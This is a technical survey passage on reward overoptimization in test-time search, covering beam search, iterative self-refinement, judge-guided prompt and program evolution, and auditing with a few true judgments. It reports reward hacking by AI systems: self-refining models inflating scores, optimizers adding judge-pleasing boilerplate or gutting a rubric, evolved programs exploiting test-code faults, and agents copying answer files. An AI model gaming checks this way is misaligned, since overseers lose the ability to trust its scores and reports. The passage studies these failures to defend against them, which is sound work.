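In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) sample from a target distribution instead of looking for the highest score. The target gives each finished answer a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times a function of its true reward. If the values of partial answers are exact, sampling each step in proportion to its base probability times its value produces this distribution. Beam search can miss the best answer even with exact values if those values are averages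 over possible endings. Suppose one step always leads to an answer with a reward of 0.6, while another leads equally often to answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0. The first step has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.45, so beam search may never find the answer with a reward of 0.9.

Small errors in the values accumulate when the sampler can only move forward. In one example, the sampler should write *a* and *b* equally often, but the scorer overrates every partial answer ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, the average number of *a*'s is too high by about half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters, it is too high by nearly five, so the output hardly resembles the target.

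Their algorithm, VGB, can also erase steps. From a partial answer u, it chooses among these moves:

- **Forward** to a continuation v, with weight p(v | u) × V̂(v), where p is the base probability and V̂ the estimated value.
- **Back** to the previous partial answer, with weight V̂(u).

Half the time it stays where it is, which the proof needs for technical reasons.

The backward move corrects for errors in the partial scores. Multiplying all the weights at u by p(u), the base probability of reaching u, gives each link in the tree the same weight in both directions. That weight is the base probability times the estimated value of the longer of the two answers the link connects. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer y has only one link, with weight p(y) × V̂(y). If the final values are exact, finished answers therefore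 appear in the target proportions, however wrong the intermediate scores are.

Errors still affect how long the walk takes. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the number of moves grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴ for answers of H steps. Most walks stop partway through an answer, so repeating them until one finishes raises the total to about H³. Without exact final values, the walk can't converge on the target, though Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that its output covers most of the target's typical answers.

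The experiments used letter sequences, balanced brackets, short Python tests and sentences without the letter e, rather than mathematical reasoning. For the Python tests, backtracking matched the target distribution of lengths more closely than forward sampling did, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for forward sampling. The gains usually required more computation.

### Pruning by likelihood

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, reach a more favourable conclusion about beam search by using the reward model only to score finished answers. During the search, they keep the partial answers that are most likely under the base model.

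Let C be 1/p, where p is the lowest probability the base model gives to the best next token at any step. In one hard case, ordinary beam search loses the best answer at least half the time unless it draws more than C²/16 samples for each partial answer. Discarding tokens that rarely appear in the sample reduces the number of samples needed to nearly linear in C, but with large constants. With C = 50, the guarantee for the filtered version requires about 11,000 samples per partial answer even in the most favourable case, while C²/16 is 156.

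Drawing more samples makes the search very unlikely to lose the best answer, but it doesn't make the final choice more accurate. The reward model contributes mainly 2ε√C̄ to the regret bound, where ε is its root-mean-square error and C̄ is the inverse of the probability that the base model generates the whole best answer. If the best token has probability one half at each of 20 steps, C̄ is about a million. With ε = 0.01, the term is then about 20, which makes the bound uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1. He and colleagues prove that in some cases a loss of this size is unavoidable, up to a constant.

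### The overrated step under each assumption

The guarantees have very different implications for the overrated step C in the small tree. If errors are independent, C1 and C2 would get fresh scores, which would probably reveal the mistake in the second round. A wider beam would help by keeping A until then. If C1 and C2 inherit the error, they can fill the beam together. Maximin search is designed for this case, but it helps only if the scorer can distinguish the sound path from the others and gives it a close enough score.

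Backtracking can leave C and return to A, but VGB's guarantee holds only if each estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, so a step with no chance of success must score zero. If C had a 1% chance of success instead of none, a score of 0.70 would be 70 times the true value. The running time depends on the fourth power of this factor, which would be about 24 million.

Under likelihood pruning, the process reward model's error about C wouldn't matter. He et al. instead assume that every beginning of the best answer is more likely under the base model than any other text of the same length, by a fixed margin per token. If C is a mistake the base model often makes, this assumption fails and the search may drop A. They prove that without the assumption, beam search with one path can lose the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

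## Evidence from iterative refinement

Iterative refinement, like beam search, compounds selection, so the same error in the learned reward can influence the result many times.

### A bound for k rounds

The limit of nᵏ mentioned earlier is an original result, not a published one, and its derivation is short. Suppose a search runs for k rounds. In each round the model writes n independent revisions of the current answer, and the search moves to the one with the highest learned reward. Let p(y′ | y) be the probability that a single revision of y is y′. As in ordinary best-of-n, selection makes the move from y to y′ at most n times likelier. Multiplying over the rounds gives

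P(sequence with selection) ≤ nᵏ × P(same sequence without selection)

Without selection, the model writes one revision per round and always accepts it. Several sequences of revisions may lead to the same final answer, but adding their probabilities does not change the factor nᵏ. The KL divergences of the rounds also add up, so the total is at most k × (log n − (n − 1)/n). The table compares three ways to use 20 samples.

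| Search | Largest density ratio | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One best-of-20 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Five rounds of best-of-4 | 1,024 | 3.2 |
| Ten rounds of best-of-2 | 1,024 | 1.9 |

Ten rounds of best-of-2 have a slightly lower KL bound than one round of best-of-20, but they could raise an answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 10%. If each of k rounds selects from the current answer and n revisions, the process can make an answer up to (n + 1)ᵏ times as likely as it would be if each round picked among all n + 1 at random.

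These are upper limits, and a real search may stay far below them. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, without a judge. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. A Gemini model compared versions of ten of the abstracts and preferred the final one every time. If revisions settle like this, extra rounds produce few new candidates to select from.

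### Comments and moving centres

A more serious limitation is that the bound compares the search with a chain of unselected revisions instead of with the base model. In most refinement loops, the model revises using the evaluator's comments, so even the unselected chain depends on the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator overrates metaphors, and its feedback leads the model to add one each round. With one revision per round there is no selection, so the density ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero, but after ten rounds the essay has ten extra metaphors.

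Keeping each revision small doesn't solve this. A trust-region method also takes small steps, but it moves its centre only after a true evaluation confirms that the new design is better, whereas a refinement loop relies only on the evaluator's score. If each edit can change the text by up to Δ, then after k rounds the answer can be as far as kΔ from the last version that anyone checked.

### Essay editing with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

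Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a loop in which only the evaluator's scores and comments guided the revisions. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, a language model acting as judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay, and the new version always replaced the old one.

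The judge, the author and the human annotators all used the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. Three annotators rated each essay, and no annotator saw more than one essay from the same run.

When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, it gave the originals scores similar to those from human annotators, but it scored the rewritten essays much higher than they did. In the last round, the human ratings fell while GPT-3.5's scores stayed high. Human ratings kept rising only on the conventions part of the rubric. On the other parts, they levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

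A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap between the judge and humans was not simply due to GPT-3.5 being a bad judge of essays. To test how the conversation mattered, Pan and colleagues let the judge and the author each see either one or three previous rounds. The gap appeared when the judge and author saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a modest one.

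Pan and colleagues suspect that when one model both writes and judges the answers, with the same history in each role, it makes the same mistakes in both. Unlike a fixed reward model, a judge that reads the history can change its standards as refinement continues.

GPT-4 did better. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but human ratings rose in the later rounds. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison can't show that size was the reason.

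### Newer models and outside judges

Experiments from 2026 mostly found that revision helped, including when a judge outside the loop scored the result. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a single revision guided by a judge raised an independent grader's average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But Pan and colleagues' annotators also saw much of the improvement in the first round, so this result doesn't show what happens in later rounds.

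In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of them rejected by a conference, through five rounds of revision. In each round, an AI scientist changed the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the paper, and then an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions scored it. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. Scores from Stanford Reviewer, a separate system that never guided the revisions, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a little over half as much.

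Both figures use each paper's best revision instead of its last, which inflates them if the scores are noisy. If repeated scores of an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five would be 0.58 above the average.

The AI scientist resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, because a loop that only exploited errors in the reward might also have removed the reviewer's objections to novelty.

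Still, in *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting with superficial edits raised an AI reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. Nobody has tested whether human reviewers would also score the rewritten papers higher. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), when a judge guided the revision of patent drafts, its scores kept rising after scores under generic revision had levelled off. The experiment didn't establish that patent professionals would see a matching improvement.

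In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) separated the value of feedback from the value of another attempt. Seven models wrote complete data science projects and graded them in all 49 writer-grader pairings. The average score rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds, with 13 points of the gain from the first revision and 5 from the second. When the six models other than the writer graded the final projects, those revised with feedback averaged 73% and those revised without it averaged 65%. In most runs, one of those six had also given the feedback, so the check wasn't fully independent.

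One measure, the share of projects whose code ran and produced a paper, needed no judge. It rose from 73% to 79% with feedback and to 80% without it. Feedback repaired more broken projects but also broke more working ones.

The scores were noisy. When the same grader scored the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes from round to round were within that noise. Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project with a high score. Only replacing real data with simulated data lowered the score substantially, so in a loop that follows such a grader, correcting the other six would do little to raise the score.

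### Revisions that programs can check

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used tasks whose results a program can check, so they didn't need a judge to measure success. They varied what the judge was given before it commented. On instruction following, the uninformed judge received the response but not the instructions. On question answering it received the question but not the source text, and on arithmetic it received the solution but not the problem. The table gives the percentage correct after one revision.

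| Feedback | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Uninformed judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only a request to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Perfect report from the checker | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On instruction following, the uninformed judge's comments led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that it had already met. When asked to revise without comments, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. Over three rounds on a subset of 300 responses, the uninformed judge's feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. With the informed judge, the gains shrank from 4.8 points in the first round to 0.2 in the third.

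This decline differs from overoptimization in best-of-n because the loop never selected the highest-scoring revision. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly flagged 185, and the model broke them by acting on those false complaints. The other 146 broke as side effects of edits made for other reasons. Acting only on the most severe complaint reduced the harm by about 60%.

A deployed judge often isn't given every requirement the answer must meet, so testing an uninformed judge is realistic. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request and hid only the detailed constraints, as if they were in a system prompt, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

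The choice of judge also mattered. The results in the table come from a Gemini judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge, performance rose on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, while the uninformed version still lowered performance on all three. More rounds are therefore not inherently harmful. On these tasks, the result depended mainly on whether the comments were correct. On arithmetic, even a request to revise without any comment made the model abandon many correct solutions.

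### Prompts that learn the judge's vocabulary

When a loop revises a shared prompt rather than a single answer, a mistake affects everything the model writes with that prompt.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one incident, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, and the prompt optimizer exploited this by adding an instruction to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

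In a separate incident, an optimizer tuned the judge's own prompt on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched those of human engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the prompt matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. It therefore matched on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the reference scores for those 39 came from another model, which Wahi had calibrated against the human scores, so errors in them could explain part of the drop.

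New test cases can expose this kind of overfitting, but not a shortcut that exploits the judge's errors on those cases too. In the largest suite, an optimized prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The similar gains suggest that the prompt wasn't overfit to its training cases, although 10.5 points is only two of the 19 held-out cases. A language model judged both groups, so if it scored boilerplate too highly, adding boilerplate could have raised both pass rates.

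Wahi's report covers one model family, mostly single runs and suites of 9 to 100 cases. It shows that these failures occur in practice, but not how often.

### Selection, prompts and weights

A later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), compares best-of-n, prompt revision and training a model's weights. The number of samples limits the KL divergence of best-of-n, but capping a prompt's length or the number of edits to it does not usefully limit the divergence from prompt revision, because one added sentence can change every answer while a long addition may change almost nothing.

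Even if the KL divergence were measured, it wouldn't show how much a method can exploit the judge. In one of Wahi's examples, a change of 0.28 nats moves the model away from an overrated answer, while a change of 0.013 nats moves it towards that answer, so the judge overstates the true reward more after the smaller change.

A second example has five possible answers, with an average true reward of 0.31 before any optimization. One judge overrates two rare answers, which together make up 4% of the model's output. Another gives its top score to the worst answer, which the model produces half the time. The table shows the true reward after best-of-n and after a limited shift of the probabilities in one direction, a simple stand-in for revising a prompt. The best-of-8 figures follow from formulas in the paper.

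| Judge's error | Best-of-8 | Best-of-4,096 | Limited shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates rare answers | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Overrates the commonest answer | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Limiting the search helps with the first judge, because a small search seldom reaches the rare answers. With the second judge, every method fails almost immediately. The example is purely numerical, and real prompts don't shift probabilities so simply, but it shows why limiting how far the search moves can't replace checking common answers.

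### Evolving an agent's program with a frozen judge

The most favourable evidence comes from a much longer search in *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026), where a judge guided 40 rounds of changes to an agent's program, the code that decides what a language model sees and how it uses its tools. The agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. The judge was also a program, which combined ordinary code with a language model's assessment.

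Teng and colleagues first revised the judge until it predicted known rewards well on clothing purchases. They then froze it and used its scores and comments to improve the shopping program on 500 tasks for other products. The search had no access to the true rewards for those tasks. The table shows average true reward over five runs that began with a simple program.

| Judge | Start | After 40 rounds | New tasks |
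|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposing the changes | 0.304 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Fixed rubric | 0.306 | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| Evolved judge | 0.315 | 0.780 | 0.792 |

The search showed no sign of overoptimization by the end. In every run, the evolved judge's final choice had the highest true reward of all the programs the run produced. The judge was less reliable earlier in the search, and in about 8 of the 40 rounds it preferred a program that wasn't the best so far.

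The judge did this even though its scores for single purchases were off by about 0.18 on average. Averaging probably helped, because each program's score was an average over 500 tasks. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, that average would be off by about 0.009. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that a program could exploit on every task, but the search apparently didn't find one.

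Most of the evolved judge's advantage came from the programs it led the model to write. Choosing perfectly among the programs from the fixed-rubric runs would have raised those runs' result only from 0.697 to 0.705. So a judge's feedback can help or hurt a search before the final program is chosen.

The judge had an important advantage over a typical reward model. Teng and colleagues used true rewards for 800 clothing tasks to develop and choose it, and the same scoring rule applied to other products. They didn't test it on tasks with a different scoring rule. The smaller differences are also uncertain because there were only five runs per condition. When the search began with a program already optimized for clothing, the evolved judge reached 0.695 and the fixed rubric 0.659, but results with the evolved judge varied by about 0.07 from run to run.

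### Faults in test code

Some searches exploit a fault in the test code instead of an error in a learned judge. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The search found a program that did nothing, and the test code accepted its output because the code never checked whether the remaining memory fit the budget. The researchers added the check and reran the tests.

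Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, describe similar problems in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). One evolved program defined a new list type and changed what its "length" meant. An AI critic checked experiments for common loopholes before they started, but the searches still often found others.

Faults in test code and a judge's bias toward certain words need different remedies. A single assertion can permanently fix a fault in the code, but the bias has no such fix. A pessimistic score or a smaller n is a poor defence against a coding fault, because once the search finds an exploit, every later version can inherit it.

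The two kinds of error can occur in the same loop. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, an optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the test code silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt.

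In another case, agents found files with the expected answers and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47 on a contract suite. Without access to the files, the same agent scored 68.1%. The copying came to light by accident, because the agents had matched a mistake in one of the 47 reference answers that no honest analysis would have produced.

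## Checking the search with a few true judgments

The copying on the contract suite was discovered only because one reference answer happened to be wrong. Developers can look for such failures deliberately by having people, automatic tests or a stronger evaluator judge some of the answers a search selects. A few hundred true judgments can help developers set n, test whether the learned reward still works at that n, and correct it where it doesn't.

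### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune to find the turning point from answers that have both a learned and a true reward. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Sample answers from the base model and record both rewards for each one.
2. Replace each learned reward with its percentile u among the answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Use the density n·u^(n−1) to calculate how often best-of-n would return each percentile.
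4. Find the n at which the average true reward stops rising, which is where ∫₀¹ r*(u)(1 + n·log u)u^(n−1) du = 0. A sum over the recorded answers replaces the integral.
5. Solve this equation by a standard root-finding method, such as bisection, and round n to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive when u is above e^(−1/n) and negative when u is below it. At n = 100, the equation therefore gives the true rewards of the top 1% of answers weights of the opposite sign to those of the rest.

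Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an answer's percentile under the learned reward. This true reward is highest at the 92nd percentile. If the best possible answer has a true reward of 1, best-of-n averages 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.27 at n = 100. The formula for the average peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good.

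Root-finding relies on the single-extremum theorem, which is too broad as stated. The root could therefore be at a trough or the lower of two peaks. Calculating the average true reward at every n from the same data avoids this problem and takes little extra computation.

A large n also requires many judgments, because few randomly sampled answers score near the top. The average density ratio of best-of-100 is about 50, so 1,000 judgments of random answers measure its result only roughly as precisely as 20 judgments of answers it selected.

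### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr̂), where λ is an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 1, three answers that score 3, 2 and 1 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

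HedgeTune fixes n and looks for the λ at which true reward and learned percentile have zero average covariance under these probabilities, across many batches of n answers. A positive covariance means a larger λ would help. Khalaf and colleagues warn that this calculation can be numerically unstable.

If the scores are percentiles u, the distribution of selected answers approaches a density proportional to e^(λu) as n grows. In that limit, selection multiplies any answer's probability by at most λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), which is about 10 for λ = 10. As with InferenceTimePessimism, there is a limit to how aggressive extra samples can make the selection.

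Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The chance that the winner's percentile is at most u is u for the guaranteed sample times e^(−μ(1−u)) for the others. Differentiating gives the density

(μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1))

The largest density ratio is μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples. μ need not be a whole number, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. For any average percentile, the KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible.

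In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the learned reward's ranking near the top. They measured success by the chance that the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. By this measure, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50, even when the reversal affected only the top 5%. At n = 50, best-of-n has a 92% chance of drawing at least one affected summary.

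They then used Coste and colleagues' data, which has 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and treated a second reward model as the true reward. When the true reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak and stayed close to it as n grew. In some runs any search lowered the true reward, so the best setting was no search. In others the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. In a later presentation, Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning also reduced the decline on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of questions with checkable answers, even with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

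The presentation describes HedgeTune as a one-time calibration on a small set of paired rewards. But the experiment with 800 prompts had about 10 million pairs, so it doesn't show how well the method works with a few hundred pairs.

### Using a tuned setting on other prompts

The HedgeTune paper reports no test of a tuned setting on prompts left out of the tuning. In the temper-and-tilt experiments, Wang and colleagues chose weights on 200 questions that also worked on the rest, which is some evidence that settings can carry over within one benchmark. Carrying a setting over to a different kind of task is riskier. The penalty weight that suited caution on GSM8K lost half of the available accuracy on BigBench-Hard.

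*Fixing the Broken Compass* reports that reward models can lower accuracy on simple questions and become worse at telling good answers from bad ones as the number of samples increases. Using a single n for all prompts is therefore a compromise between easy and hard ones.

The formula from the HedgeTune example shows how poor the compromise can be. Suppose the true reward peaks at the 67th percentile on half of the prompts and at the 99th on the other half, so that the exponent is 2 for the first half and 100 for the second, instead of 12.

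| n | Peak at 67th percentile | Peak at 99th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.376 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.319 |
| 80 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.375 |

The best single n is 3, which is only slightly better than n = 80. If the second kind made up 55% of the prompts instead of half, the best n would jump to about 85, so a change in what users ask is a reason to tune n again. Choosing n separately for each kind would raise the average to 0.68, which may be worth the extra judgments if a developer can tell the kinds apart.

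### Agreement within a prompt

Developers often check a reward model or a judge by its overall correlation with true judgments. This can be misleading, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. A judge that gives 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one may correlate well with true quality, but it can't help choose between answers to the same question.

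*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest GPT-5 score gave 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. That answer was the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

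Ties were part of the problem, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. But when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers, the final choices were worse than with separate scores. The share fell from 26% to 12% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% in a small test with GPT-5.

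The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. A useful test takes several answers from the model that the judge will be used with and measures how much selection improves the result.

### A trust region for best-of-n

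The procedure below is an original, untested proposal that adapts the trust-region method to best-of-n. The number of samples n acts as the radius, and true judgments replace the engineer's simulations.

1. Choose a starting n, such as 16.
2. Take a random sample of real prompts. For each one, draw n answers and find the highest-scoring answer among all n and among the first n/4.
3. If these are different answers, ask a judge which is better, without showing the scores. If they are the same, no judgment is necessary.
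4. Use calibrated scores to predict how often the winner from all n answers will be judged better.
5. Calculate ρ = (measured win rate − 50%) / (predicted win rate − 50%).
6. If ρ is at least 0.75, multiply n by 4. If it is between 0.10 and 0.75, keep n. If it is below 0.10, divide n by 4. After any change, return to step 2 with new prompts.

The comparison is with n/4 instead of the base model because search can keep beating the base model long after the turning point. In the answer-length example, best-of-1,000 still gains 1.32 over an average answer, which is less than the 1.41 gained by best-of-100.

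The prediction needs calibrated scores because a learned reward's scale may not match people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning. Suppose judges choose it only 60% of the time, whatever n is. Then ρ would be 10/23, or 0.43, in every audit, and n would never increase, even though the reward model was as reliable at large n as at small n. Fitting σ(a × score difference) to judged pairs corrects the scale; in this example, a would be about 0.4. If those pairs come from searches with a smaller n, a later fall in ρ indicates that the relation between score and quality has changed.

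Landesberg found that calibrating scores by rescaling them, without changing their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but had almost no effect on the choice of answer.

In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand is worthless but scores far above the rest. Suppose judges choose the better answer 75% of the time. On ordinary pairs the reward model is almost always right, so the predicted win rate is 75%. Let q be the chance that none of the 3n/4 extra answers is faulty. When the extra answers change the winner, the new winner is truly better with probability 0.75q/(1 − 0.25q). The table shows the average results audits would give in this example.

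| n | Compared with | Predicted win rate | Measured win rate | ρ | Next n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 75% | 74% | 0.97 | 64 |
| 64 | 16 | 75% | 72% | 0.88 | 256 |
| 256 | 64 | 75% | 64% | 0.56 | 256 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 75% | 45% | −0.21 | 256 |

The procedure settles at n = 256 whether it starts at 16 or 1,024. The average true reward there is 2.19, close to the peak of 2.28 near n = 130. If the reward model were useless at every n, the procedure would reduce n to 1, which means no search.

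A real audit has sampling error. To detect a win rate p that differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, the number of judgments is about

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 judgments, or 13 hours at one comparison a minute. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 190, and 52% takes about 4,900. With 780 judgments and a predicted win rate of 75%, the 95% interval for ρ is about ±0.14. If the predicted win rate were 60%, the interval would widen to about ±0.35, which is often too wide to determine whether to enlarge n or keep it.

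### Errors the audit misses

A win rate doesn't measure the size of mistakes. In the example, 78% of the new winners are truly better when n rises from 64 to 256, yet the average true reward falls from 2.20 to 2.19. If the faulty answers had a true reward of −10 instead of 0, every figure in the table would stay the same, but the average would fall from 1.58 to −0.07.

Judges could rate how serious each mistake is, but the audit also has to find the mistakes. If a search returns a disastrous answer once in a thousand prompts, a sample of 780 selected answers will contain no disastrous answers 46% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 3,000 judgments, or about 30,000 if the search returns one only once in 10,000 prompts. For such errors, the density ratio bound is more useful than an audit of win rates. If the base model gives a disastrous answer at most once in a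 million tries, best-of-256 returns one at most about once in 3,900. The base model's rate is hard to establish, so developers also need tests designed to provoke the errors they fear most.

A stronger language model could supply many more judgments than people, but it may share the reward model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two classifier-like judges with ordinary language-model judges on seven benchmarks with human judgments. On criteria with graded ratings, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with people, and even each vendor's stronger model repeated the same errors. Referring uncertain cases from a classifier to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. If the stronger model shared an error with the reward model, ρ would stay close to 1 in an audit while the true reward fell. People or tests therefore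 need to check some of the stronger model's verdicts on selected answers.

### New labels as infill

Audit judgments can also serve as training data. A new preference label on a high-scoring answer works like an infill point because it improves the reward model in a region the search has reached. In the example, the faulty answer would be the new winner in about 170 of 780 judged comparisons between best-of-256 and best-of-64, over a hundred times as often as the roughly 1.6 times a faulty answer would appear in 780 random pairs.

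Labeling uncertain answers corresponds to the exploratory side of expected improvement. It can reveal good answers that the reward model underrates and that an audit of winners would miss. Its value depends on how uncertainty is measured. Landesberg compared ways of choosing a quarter of 500 prompts for true judgment, with the judge deciding the rest. Choosing prompts at random gave an average quality of 0.798. Choosing those where the top two scores were closest gave only 0.800, probably because those scores were nearly always tied. Asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals gave 0.808, compared with 0.836 for the best possible choice. The intervals were useful even though they contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

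These results concern correcting individual choices, and the best labels for retraining may differ. Either way, the audit should include a random sample of prompts. With reference scores for a random 10% of prompts, Landesberg estimated that the judge achieved 23% of the possible improvement (95% interval, 17% to 29%), close to the full-data figure of 21%. Concentrating on prompts with close scores made such estimates less precise. When half of the prompts had reference scores, the variance was twice that of random sampling.

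### Retraining the reward model

Retraining on the new labels should bring diminishing returns, because the remaining errors become harder to find. Suppose retraining removes the one-in-a-thousand fault from the example but leaves another that affects one answer in 100,000. The same 780 comparisons between best-of-256 and best-of-64 would contain about two examples of the remaining fault, compared with about 170 of the first. Finding more examples would take a much larger search or a test aimed at that fault.

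Gao and colleagues' logarithmic estimate for reinforcement learning also implies diminishing returns, since going from one reward model to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. But they didn't test this by repeatedly retraining reward models, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly the benefit shrinks in practice.

Repeated retraining may also leave some errors in place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. This is more likely when another language model supplies the new labels, because the reward model can learn the labeling model's mistakes. Labels from people or tests reduce this risk, but a small set can still lead to overfitting, as with the judge prompt tuned on 15 code directories in Wahi's report.

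Each retrained reward model also needs a new audit. It ranks the base model's answers differently, so the top answers may have errors that did not appear in the previous audit. A developer can start again from a small n, with prompts that were not used in the retraining.
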